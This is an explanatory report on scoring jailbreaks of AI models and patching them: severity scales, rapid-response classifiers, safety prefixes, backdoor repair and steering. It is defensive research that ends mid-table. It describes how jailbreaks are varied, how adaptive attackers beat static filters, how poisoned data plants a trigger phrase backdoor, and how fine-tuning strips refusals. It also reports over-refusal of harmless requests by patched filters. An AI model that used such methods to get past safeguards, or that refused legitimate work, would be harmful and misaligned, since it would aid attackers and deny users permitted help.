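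The grader can correct for this by raising the level, but can never lower it below the initial result. A single output may justify a higher level, for instance if the model reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. The grader may also raise the level if the jailbreak can be combined with other unfixed ones. The lack of a near-term fix may justify a higher level too, so severity depends partly on how quickly the developer can patch.

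### Scoring the Amazon technique

The scores below are an inference from Anthropic's criteria and published tests, not a rating by the company.

Weaker models matched the reported results in Anthropic's tests, so the technique gave no added capability to an attacker who already had those models. Its capability gain is therefore zero, which places it at level 0 and ends the scoring.

Because capability gain scores zero, the technique's scores on the other axes don't count. Breadth would be above the minimum because "fix this code" worked on several vulnerabilities, although Anthropic confirmed only one exploit. Ease of weaponization would fall somewhere in the middle, because the prompt requires no skill but the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the answers into test scripts. Discoverability arguably deserved a zero while Amazon kept the technique confidential, though the wording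 is so ordinary that a programmer could use it by accident. It gets the full score now that Luta Security has published the wording. If a grader gave capability gain even one point, all of these scores would count, and the total could reach a level that calls for action.

A grader might well give that point, since Anthropic has published no test of the technique on harder code. The scale can rate what the technique has been shown to do, but the officials who suspended Fable 5 feared what else it might unlock. For a finding like this one, a provisional level and a deadline for testing on harder code would be more useful than a final zero.

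### When other tools catch up

Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let someone use a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have scored high on capability gain. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would score 0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

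Comparing a jailbreak with what attackers can get elsewhere is a sensible guide to urgency, because blocking something they can already get mostly inconveniences the developer's own customers. But the comparison changes as tools do, so a score is close to meaningless without a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, and developers should grade old findings again when they release a stronger model.

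The moving baseline is a bigger problem when the other tools are rival AI models that also have weak safeguards. In July 2026, a UK government agency found universal jailbreaks that unlocked dangerous cyber abilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They appeared at least as severe as the one behind Fable 5's suspension, according to *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* (Kahn, 2026). If a jailbroken GPT-5.6 counts as a tool that attackers already have, a similar jailbreak of Fable 5 scores lower, and vice versa, so each company could use the other's failure to excuse its own. Anthropic's comparison for the Amazon technique avoided this problem because the weaker models needed no bypass. The scale would be safer if every comparison had to meet that condition.

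0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an older scoring system, gives a higher score to a technique that breaks more models from more vendors. But Anthropic's breadth axis counts only targets and types of attack, so a jailbreak gets no extra points for working on every leading model. NDAs also make this kind of jailbreak the hardest to share.

### What software scores got wrong

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave vendors and security teams a common language, but it has worked badly as a guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on it. CVSS does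 not account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to attack. A later system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and can achieve the same reduction in risk with an eighth of the repair work.

The four CJS axes have the same gap, since none of them records whether attackers are already using the jailbreak. US officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had used the Fable 5 technique, but under the draft a grader could take that into account only by choosing to raise the level. The axes also leave out what the model is connected to. In Resilient Cyber's example, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with control over a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

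AI developers can fill the first gap more easily than software vendors can. A vendor rarely sees what happens on its customers' machines, but Anthropic runs Fable 5 on servers it controls and can search the traffic for a reported technique. Self-assessment already gives each suspicious conversation a priority. The number of accounts using a jailbreak would be a sensible fifth axis, at least for models that developers host themselves.

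### Who does the grading

Even with better axes, the conflict of interest would remain. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue, a developer that advertises how well its model withstands attack has a reason to grade successful attacks leniently. The rule against lowering a level gives little protection, because the developer also sets the scores used to determine that level, and a single zero on capability gain ends the process. Anthropic's published tests of weaker models are better than an unexplained verdict, but Anthropic chose the problems and ran the tests.

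In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed another CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades them on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond to the first three of Anthropic's axes. The proposal has broader backing than Anthropic's earlier draft, for which Anthropic had not named OpenAI or Meta among its partners. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit with six members, which its executive director listed in testimony to Congress as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). If all six adopt one system, outsiders could compare their grades, but the companies would still be grading themselves under rules written by a body they support.

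Governments could grade jailbreaks instead. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US government to collect jailbreak reports centrally, assess their severity and respond accordingly. But officials have their own biases, and in June they imposed export controls over a finding that would probably score zero on Anthropic's scale.

Independent testers are another option. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. The UK agency had reported its universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 less than three weeks earlier. OpenAI may have fixed them by then, or the agency may have tried harder than FAR.AI. A dollar figure is easy to understand,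 but it depends on how skilled and persistent the testers are.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would accept reports all year, grade them against one rubric and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. Researchers would keep quiet for a limited period while developers worked on a fix, then publish and receive credit and a reward. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has played a similar role for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, though it still depends on developers choosing to respond. A clearing house would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, making it an attractive target for thieves.

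The proposal includes publishing how often each model is jailbroken, how severely, and how long the developer takes to fix it. For the Amazon technique, outsiders can tell only that the fix took at most 19 days. Publishing fix times would put pressure on slow developers, but it could also encourage developers to rush out filters that block only the reported wording, so each time would need to be published with results from a test on reworded attacks. The figures would also help settle whether fixing jailbreaks has to take long, a point on which Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree with Google. They say it does not, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples.

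## RapidResponseBench: blocking a class of jailbreaks from a few examples

The idea that a few examples are enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks comes from a November 2024 experiment. By then, attackers had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how well a breakable system could recover once its developer had seen an attack succeed, rather than seeking a defence that withstands every attack. They published the test as a benchmark called RapidResponseBench. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which adopted the method for its own models six months later.

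### From one attack to a thousand variants

The benchmark covers six published families of jailbreak, some of which work in a single message and others over a conversation. The researchers ran them on three separate lists of 100 harmful requests. The first list supplied examples that a defence could learn from. The second tested the patched system on held-out attacks, which were the same attacks with new requests. The third used altered attacks, which the researchers changed to imitate someone adapting a technique after a developer has blocked it.

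A defence gets very few examples, and in the main results only one from each family. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the example, summarises the technique and writes a new attack in the same style for a different harmful request, repeating this 1,000 times per family. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation. The defence then adapts using the original example, the variants and a collection of harmless requests.

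Some variants are useless. One was supposed to be a request for bomb-making instructions but was instead a question about how to build a device to warn the community in an emergency.

The researchers tested three systems, built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each used Llama Guard 2, a small open classifier from Meta, as its input filter. To see how often a patched system refused harmless requests, they used WildChat, a public collection of real messages to ChatGPT from which automated tools had removed inappropriate content.

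### Five defences

All five defences use the variants, but they change different parts of the system.

| Defence | How it works | What it changes | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | A language model writes text-matching patterns for the known attacks, and the system blocks any request that matches one | Adds a pattern filter in front of the model | Strong on held-out attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
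| Fine-tuned input classifier | Training continues on attacks, variants and an equal number of harmless requests | The input filter's weights | Best on both |
| Embedding classifier | Software turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), and a simple statistical model sorts the lists | Adds a second, very small classifier | Loses much of its effect on altered attacks |
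| Classifier shown similar attacks | The system looks up the five known attacks or variants most like the request and shows them to the input filter as examples | The text that the input filter reads | Loses less of its effect on altered attacks |
| Defensive suffix | A language model writes a short reminder of the main model's principles, which the system adds after the user's request | The text that the main model reads | Sometimes better on altered attacks than on held-out ones |

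None of these defenses is a model patch. The suffix most closely resembles an edit to the system prompt. An outsider could audit the regular expressions and suffixes by reading them, but publishing them would also show attackers what to avoid.

### What a 240-fold reduction means

With one example from each family, the fine-tuned classifier reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on held-out attacks (more than 240-fold) and 93.6% on altered ones (more than 15-fold). About 0.4% of the earlier successes remained for held-out attacks and 6.4% for altered ones, so from the same starting rate, an altered attack would be about 15 times as likely to get through as a held-out one.

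Fold figures leave out how often the attacks worked to begin with. Another published result allows a rough estimate. Over both test sets together, about 1.3% of attacks still succeeded against the fine-tuned classifier. If both sets started from the same rate r, then:

r × (1/240 + 0.064) / 2 ≈ 1.3%, so r ≈ 38%

On that assumption, the patch lowered the attack success rate from about 38% to 0.16% for held-out attacks and to 2.4% for altered ones. Each test set had at most 1,800 attacks (100 requests, six families and three systems), so 0.16% is at most about three successes. The patch clearly stopped nearly all of these attacks, but three more successes would have cut the reduction for held-out attacks from about 240-fold to about 120-fold, so the difference between those two figures means little.

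Most of the improvement came from the variants. Without them, the fine-tuned classifier let through 12% of attacks on average. For this comparison, the researchers copied the single example until the training set was as large as the one with 1,000 variants, so the improvement came from variety rather than the amount of data. Variants also roughly halved the attacks' success rates against regular expressions and the embedding classifier. They hardly improved the suffix, but it had beaten both the regular expressions and the fine-tuned classifier when there were no variants. It might therefore serve as a stopgap while a developer generates training data.

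The quality of the model that writes the variants mattered less. Peng and colleagues tried models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest cut the rate of attacks that still succeeded against the fine-tuned classifier by about 40%, though results didn't improve steadily between the two, and the other defences gained little. This helps smaller developers, who can generate more variants even if they can't run the largest models.

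All five defences refused more WildChat requests than the unpatched system did. The fine-tuned classifier had the smallest increase, partly because the researchers set its blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. They had also trained it on harmless WildChat requests, which they acknowledge may explain some of the good result. Everyday chat is an easy test because it probably contains few questions like those of a virologist or a security engineer, whom a safety classifier is most likely to block by mistake.

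### Anthropic's version

Anthropic included the method in its plans in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with additional classifiers to block help with biological weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier classifier. The company sorted the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

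This is a harder test than the held-out attacks in the benchmark, because people wrote these prompts and could change their approach over time. The result is also closer to the benchmark's figure for altered attacks. But Anthropic had thousands of prompts to learn from, while Peng and colleagues used one per family. The people in the second half were also still attacking the old classifier, so they had no chance to respond to the new one.

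Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Deploying it could add days. Anthropic expected to make most such fixes in 1 to 10 days, and allowed weeks to months for attacks that required a new type of defence. A companion document, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), has a looser target of "days to weeks", depending on how serious the threat is. If retraining Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier in 2026 took about as long as this test did, retraining accounted for only a few hours of the model's 18-day absence.

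The test also revealed a problem that probably would not have shown up on WildChat. On datasets such as GPQA-bio, a set of graduate-level biology questions, the share of questions wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic attributed the rise to the classifier blocking more questions about general biology, and expected that training it on more harmless, advanced questions would correct this.

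### Sangfor's production line

The best evidence that such a correction works comes from Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen company that sells a safety classifier to businesses. The classifier is small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and screens both requests and answers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor has updated it since April 2026.

Each update starts when staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples of it, which takes about two hours. Language models then write roughly 4,000 training conversations in five hours, half of them harmless. Automated checks spend three more hours sending back mislabelled conversations and selecting the ones to train on, favouring those the current classifier gets wrong. Training takes six hours. The whole process takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs an extra round of training.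 Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours per threat doing this work by hand.

The harmless half of the data has a large effect. When the threat is a new harmful topic, such as help with gambling, all the harmless examples resemble harmful requests, for instance by asking for material that discourages gambling. When the threat is a new style of attack, the system rewrites mostly ordinary requests in that style so that the classifier does not treat the style as a sign of harm.

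Before its update on role-play attacks, the classifier caught 97% of the harmful requests in the test but also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. After the update, it caught 98% and blocked 1.7%. On gambling, the share of harmful requests caught rose from 43% to 99%, while false positives fell from 18% to 1.5%. Patching a filter can therefore stop more attacks while blocking fewer harmless requests, at least when the old filter handled that kind of request badly.

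Sangfor also has a numerical rule for when an update may go out. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of blocked requests that are harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Sangfor multiplies the result by 100. An update must score at least 95 on the new threat, and its score on any earlier threat may not fall more than 5 points below that of the version in use. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new data and tries again. If it is between 90 and 95, the update gets the extra round of training. After two failures, a person takes over.

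This is a proper regression test, but it compares each update only with the version before it, so a loss of four points per update would pass every time and add up to 20 points after five updates. In practice, the losses did not build up. The score on the first new threat was 96.7 after its own update and 96.2 after the sixth. Sangfor retrains the classifier from the same base model each time, on all the data it has kept, which helps preserve earlier fixes. Starting from the base model also makes rollback simple, because nothing from a discarded version carries over into the next.

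The 5-point limit applies only to the threats from earlier updates. After the gambling update, the score on one general safety benchmark fell from 77.8 to 73.8, then rose to 76.8 two updates later. Anyone who copies this rule should probably apply it to general benchmarks too.

Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the variants are weak in such languages. It also handles only single requests or exchanges, not attacks spread over a long conversation. Ming and colleagues released nine of their test sets, so outsiders can run other filters on the same threats.

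Finding a new threat is harder to automate than training on it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that looks for unusual requests and keeps training on them after release. It reached its best defence in a median of two update steps, against four for a version of Llama Guard, and kept almost all of what it had learned before. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on Sangfor's six threats, its detector completely missed two, both misinformation written in ordinary language that did not look like an attack. On misinformation about territorial sovereignty, AdaptiveGuard scored 18.8, while Sangfor's updated classifier scored 99. Somebody first had to decide that this topic was harmful, and the same process would block any other political claim the operator listed.

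*Rapid Poison* found that when a defense learns automatically from attacks, attackers can corrupt that learning through the attack samples. Sangfor has kept human confirmation at the start of each update, partly to make this harder.

### Attackers who adapt

RapidResponseBench includes altered attacks, but the researchers chose the alterations in advance. A real attacker can watch what the patched system blocks and try something else. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the defence learns may design attacks to evade it.

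Attacking programs that revise their prompts after each failure do much better than fixed ones. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a filter that stopped almost every instance of a fixed attack failed in about a third of episodes once the attacker adapted. The filters in that test did not change during the attack, so the figure describes the period between patches. It is far above the 2.4% estimated for altered attacks in Peng's benchmark, although the systems differ too much for a direct comparison. A developer who tests a patch only on variants prepared beforehand will almost certainly overestimate how well it works.

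Attackers need time to adapt. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier classifier, 339 people got past the safeguards for the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, and each needed at least an estimated 33 hours. Someone who already had answers to seven questions still spent three hours or more on the last. If a patch forces attackers to repeat even part of this work, frequent patching can wear them down even if the filter is never perfect.

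Some evidence on repeated attacks comes from a game in which players protect their own AI systems and attack those of others. The attacks are prompt injections, meaning text that gets a system to ignore its owner's instructions. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) reports that later attacks of the same family succeeded 55% of the time when the owner left a beaten defence unchanged, and less often when the owner changed it. Players who change their defences may also be better defenders in general, so the change might not explain the whole difference.

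Owners deployed a changed defence within a week after only 21% of breaches, mainly because most did not return to the game in that time. Those who did return changed their defence after 78% of breaches, but tried the successful attack on their own system after only 42%. At least a third of the returning owners' breaches therefore led to a new defence that its owner had not tested against the attack that beat the old one. Companies should do better than players of a game, but this test is easy to skip under pressure.

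### The time before a patch

The benchmark starts once the developer has an example of the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it to the user, even if not in time to block it. In practice, recognising it can take days or never happen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, which makes the time before they learn about it the larger problem.

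In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimated how often users would find an effective universal jailbreak in public. It expected this on one day in every five to ten, or less. If the periods do not overlap, the arithmetic is simple:

share of time exposed = days to notice and fix a jailbreak / days between new jailbreaks

A developer who takes three days to notice and fix each jailbreak can limit a model's vulnerability to one day in ten only if new jailbreaks appear at most once a month. Cutting the training time from a day to 40 minutes helps a little, but cutting the time to notice from two weeks to two days helps much more. Anthropic's figure was a forecast, and it left out jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves.

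The harm an attacker can do in the meantime depends on how much help they need. Anthropic assumed that a person without expert knowledge would have to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months to build a biological weapon, so a jailbreak that works for two days would be of limited use. The company admitted it could be wrong, since someone might get a good plan quickly and carry it out without further help.

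The assumption fits cyberattacks less well because a single answer may contain a working exploit, which a later patch cannot take back. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may not be enough on its own when one harmful output can do serious damage. They also mention that people may first try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word. A developer who notices could block the technique before anyone uses it for something worse.

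### Four models in July 2026

The detailed results behind FAR.AI's leaderboard give some idea of how far safeguards had come by mid-2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 that an experienced tester put together. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

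| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5. The true counts may be higher, because the automated graders missed about 24% of successful jailbreaks in a check against human judgements. The costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating real prices. Fable 5 already had its retrained cybersecurity classifier when it was tested.

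Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. They note that Anthropic deployed classifiers with Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed layered defences with its ChatGPT Agent two months later. This fits the idea that regular patching makes a system stronger over time. But the test measured each system as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of rapid response from that of refusal training or other filters. It also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which are the most likely to defeat a patched filter.

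With the expert's combinations, FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, it found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more. Whatever SpaceXAI changed to protect against misuse in biology did not extend to chemistry or explosives. Sangfor tries to prevent such gaps when it generates training data. If a new attack technique could apply to any harmful request, Sangfor's system rejects any batch of variants that does not cover all ten of the company's harm categories.

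## Safety patches inside the model, compared with the next release

A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers may have no safety classifier around it, and if the model misbehaves, the company usually has to wait for the vendor's next version. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM, proposes a "safety policy patch" to use in the meantime. The patch is a learned prefix that makes an old model answer more like a safer one.

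### Fifty vectors in front of every prompt

A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers. The patch consists of 50 extra vectors that the software places in front of the user's prompt. The model processes them like the start of its input, so they work much like a system prompt, except that nobody can read them because they don't stand for any words. Removing them restores the old model exactly, which makes rollback easy.

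In the smallest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, each vector has 4,096 numbers, and the whole model has about 6.7 billion:

50 × 4,096 = 204,800, and 204,800 / 6.7 billion ≈ 0.003%

The patch takes up 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the model.

Ideally, training would find the prefix that brings the old model's probabilities as close as possible to those of the safer one:

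P* = arg min_P E_x [ KL( π_M′(· | x) ‖ π_M(· | [P; x]) ) ]

M is the faulty model, M′ is the safer reference model, x is a training prompt, and [P; x] is x with the prefix P in front. π is a model's probabilities for the next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. E_x averages over the training prompts, and P* is the prefix with the smallest average divergence.

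A vendor often can't see the reference model's probabilities, for example if it belongs to another company. Arif and colleagues therefore use only its written answers, in two stages. In the first, M′ answers each prompt, and training adjusts the prefix so that M becomes more likely to write the same answer y*, token by token:

L₁(P) = −Σ_(x, y*) Σ_t log π_M(y*_t | [P; x], y*_<t)

Here y*_t is the answer's token at position t, and y*_<t is everything before it. The second stage, called direct preference optimization, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. The better one, y_w, comes from M′, and the worse one, y_l, comes from M:

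L₂(P) = −E[ log σ(β·r) ]

r = log( π_M(y_w | [P; x]) / π_M(y_w | x) ) − log( π_M(y_l | [P; x]) / π_M(y_l | x) )

The value of r rises when the prefix makes the better answer more likely or the worse one less likely. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β is set to 0.1. Software discards pairs in which the two answers are about equally safe or the "better" one is still unsafe. In the toxicity tests, the first stage alone hardly reduced toxic answers, and the second alone made the text much less fluent.

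### Tests on three kinds of harm

Arif and colleagues trained separate patches for toxic language, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests. Lower numbers are better in all three tests.

| Test | Model | Unpatched | Patched | Safer reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: prompts with at least one toxic answer in 25 | Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 98.3% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
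| | Aya 23 8B | 96.7% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Gender bias: sentences with a gendered word | Llama 2 7B | 29% | 1% | 0% |
| | Vicuna 7B | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| | Vicuna 13B | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests: attack success rate | Gemma 2 9B | 68% | 0% | 0% |
| | Mistral 7B | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 68% | 0% | 0% |

Two patched models did better on toxicity than the references they had learned from. This may be because the preferred answer in each training pair was the least toxic of 25 that the reference had written. A written instruction to "generate safe responses" did far less, leaving Llama 2 at 83%. The patches also worked on a second set of prompts not used in training.

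The toxicity patches made the text somewhat less fluent, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for another language model to predict. Perplexity rose from 8.7 to 10.9 for Llama 2 and from 8.0 to 14.4 for Llama 3. Llama 3's safer reference scored only 9.5. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, barely changed for either model, but Aya's fell from 49.4% to 44.0%. On the computer security questions, Aya's accuracy fell from 66% to 52%.

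The bias results are weaker than they look. The measure in the table counts any gendered word, even a correct "she" for a woman. A second measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to female and male words before it writes anything. For Vicuna 13B, this measure fell only from 0.45 to 0.43, while the reference reached 0.14. The patched model had stopped using gendered words, but its probabilities still favored one gender almost as much as before.

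One pair of printed examples also suggests that the bias patch made answers generic. The patched Vicuna 7B continued a sentence about a friend who likes gray and another about a friend who likes collecting by describing both friends in nearly identical words, as outgoing people who enjoy travel. Perplexity does not detect this because stock phrases can be fluent.

To test patching on harmful requests, the researchers first made each model too compliant by training it on ordinary instructions, then checked whether a patch could restore its refusals. The patch stopped all 320 test requests. It also stopped three kinds of jailbreak that had always worked on the unpatched models, although one of these, a program that revised its own prompts, had only five tries per request.

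But Arif and colleagues did not report how often these patched models refused harmless requests. This patch was trained only on harmful prompts paired with refusals, so nothing in the training examples discouraged refusing everything, and a model that refused every request would also score 0%. Perplexity rose from about 2 to about 9, which may only reflect the change from answers to refusals, since the reference models had the same reported scores. It is odd that the scores match to four decimal places, because the printed refusals differ slightly in wording.

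### What the small models can and can't show

All of these models date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters. Their age matters less than how unsafe they were before patching. A patch that stops a model from answering two thirds of plainly worded harmful requests is correcting a very large safety problem. The big developers' 2026 models already refuse such requests. Their developers need to stop rare jailbreaks without disturbing the refusals and answers that are already right, and these tests provide little evidence about whether the patches can do that.

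Model size could even help, since Google researchers found in 2021 that learned prefixes become more competitive with full fine-tuning as models grow. Finding a reference model may be harder. A vendor can patch an old model by copying its successor's behaviour, but its latest model has no successor. The reference doesn't have to come from the same family, though. Llama 2 gave fewer toxic answers after learning from Aya than after learning from a safer Llama 2. A weaker model that refuses reliably might therefore be good enough to teach refusals.

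### Patches that undo each other

Software vendors issue one patch after another and expect the earlier ones to keep working. Arif and colleagues tested whether this holds for Llama 2. After their first patch, which targeted toxicity, the model still gave toxic answers to 43% of prompts, compared with 12.5% in their main test of the same model. Results therefore seem to depend heavily on details of the training.

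They then tried three ways of adding a patch for gender bias. Averaging the two prefixes brought the toxic rate back to 100%. Placing the second prefix behind the first gave 83%. The best method, continuing to train the first prefix on bias while mixing in old toxicity examples, still gave 58%. When they added a third patch, for harmful requests, the toxic rate reached 85% with continued training and 93% with stacked prefixes, although the newest patch worked well in both cases.

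The paper's conclusion that patches can be combined by simple concatenation contradicts its own results. Sangfor's five-point limit for classifier updates would have blocked all of these combinations. A vendor could instead train the prefix from scratch on all known problems each time, as Sangfor does with its classifier, but the experiments did not include that method.

### Correcting the report and leaving the cause

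Developers can also change the weights. The simplest way is to fine-tune the model on its failures. LoRA, a common shortcut, trains only a small set of weights added to the model. It reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix, but required training about 200 times as many parameters. It also slowed the model's answers by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the prefix, though developers can usually avoid most of that delay by merging the added weights into the original ones.

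More precise methods edit selected weights. ROME looks for the layer that holds a particular fact and changes the fact there. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning update into a more targeted one. Both were designed to correct facts, such as who holds an office, and researchers have tried similar edits to remove personal information. A safety fault is harder to define because the bad answer a user reports may not show what caused it.

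*Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case of this, a backdoor. An attacker poisons the fine-tuning data so that the model refuses harmful requests as usual but complies when the prompt contains a secret phrase. In most of the tests, the phrase was "Current year: 2026". A user reports one harmful answer, and the developer doesn't know that the phrase caused it.

The model already refuses the reported request when the trigger phrase is absent, so training it to refuse that version teaches it nothing new. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, this training lowered the attack success rate only from 95% to 92%. Training on 150 harmful prompts with refusals, also without the phrase, left the rate between 88% and 96% across five kinds of backdoor. ROME and MEND never got it below 91% in 20 combinations of backdoor and task. Arif's prefix left it at 90% or more in 17 of the 20, but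 Gao and colleagues say little about how they trained the prefix, so a better version might do more.

Patcher first looks for the phrase. It calculates how strongly each token in the reported prompt affects the probability of the harmful answer:

S_i = ‖ ∇_(e_i) [ −log P(r | x) ] ‖

Here x is the reported prompt, r is the harmful answer, and e_i is the vector for token i. The gradient ∇ shows how the bracketed quantity responds to small changes in that vector, and S_i is the gradient's length. The method splits the tokens into high and low groups by S_i and treats the high group as the suspected trigger. It then inserts this trigger into 150 other harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse those prompts both with and without the trigger. Two penalties keep the model's probabilities close to their old values on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts without the trigger.

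The repair brought the attack success rate down to 5% or less in all 20 combinations, and accuracy on the customer's task fell by at most five points. Without the penalties, the repair still removed the backdoor, but accuracy on a task with two possible answers fell to 49%, no better than guessing. The repair took 23 minutes on a model with 32 billion parameters.

Most jailbreaks don't depend on a planted phrase, so Patcher can't be expected to work as well on them. Narrow corrections are a more general problem, which is why Peng and colleagues trained their filters on variants. Patcher does something similar inside the model, but has the advantage that a backdoor has a single cause to find.

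### Safety against the customer's task

Many companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. This can remove the model's refusals, sometimes deliberately. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on just 100 harmful examples, after which it gave safe answers to only 18% of harmful requests. The company can then add a safety patch to the customer's weights:

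θ = θ_base + Δ_user + λ·Δ_patch

θ_base stands for the original weights, Δ_user for the changes from the customer's training, and λ for the strength of the patch. To get Δ_patch, earlier methods train an unsafe copy of the original model and subtract its weights from the original ones. The result is a direction in the weights that leads away from unsafe behaviour.

The patch can damage the customer's changes because both alter the same weights. With RESTA, one of the earlier methods, raising λ increased the share of safe answers from a malicious customer's model from 10.5% to 74.4%. The same setting cut the score of an honest customer's model for summarising dialogues from 50.4% to 6.3%. A company with thousands of customers can't easily choose a λ that suits them all. Another method, SafeDelta, restored safety almost completely after a customer had trained a model on harmful examples mixed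 with maths problems, but its accuracy in maths fell from 40% to 2%.

Li and colleagues tried to learn a patch that interferes less. They simulated a customer whose training gradually makes the model unsafe. After each training step, they adjusted the patch to restore refusals and preserve the model's answers to ordinary tasks, so the patch had to work on many damaged versions of the model. The company trains the patch once for each base model and adds it to every customer's version without seeing the customer's data.

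In the main tests, at least 94% of answers to harmful requests were safe, and scores on the customers' tasks stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models' scores. Crude patches may therefore have been largely responsible for the conflict between safety and task performance. But the tasks were summaries, database queries and school mathematics, which contain few requests that resemble harmful ones. A model fine-tuned for a virologist would be a harder test, because more of the legitimate requests would look harmful. Li and colleagues leave such borderline requests, and attackers who adapt to the patch, to later work.

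*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) presents a patch for fine-tuned models that requires no training. The patch did about as well overall as RESTA on a Llama model, but had sharper trade-offs between safety and other abilities on a Qwen model. This paper, too, leaves adaptive jailbreaks to future work.

### Harmless neighbours

The missing test in much of this work is whether a patch also blocks harmless requests that look like the one it is meant to stop. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, built such a test. They call the patches they measured "activation patching", but all four are forms of activation steering, which changes the model's activations while it answers:

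h′ = h + α·v

Here h is the activation vector at some layer, v is a direction associated with refusing, and α sets the strength. The weights stay the same. The results therefore don't directly apply to learned prefixes or weight edits, although the test would work for them.

The researchers collected 400 harmful answers from eight open models, 50 from each. In the main experiment, they tested the patches on four of these models. For each failure, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants of the original request, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless requests that resembled it. Half of the harmless requests kept the original's structure, and half reused its alarming words. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B diverged widely.

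| Steering method | When it steers | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change in MMLU accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
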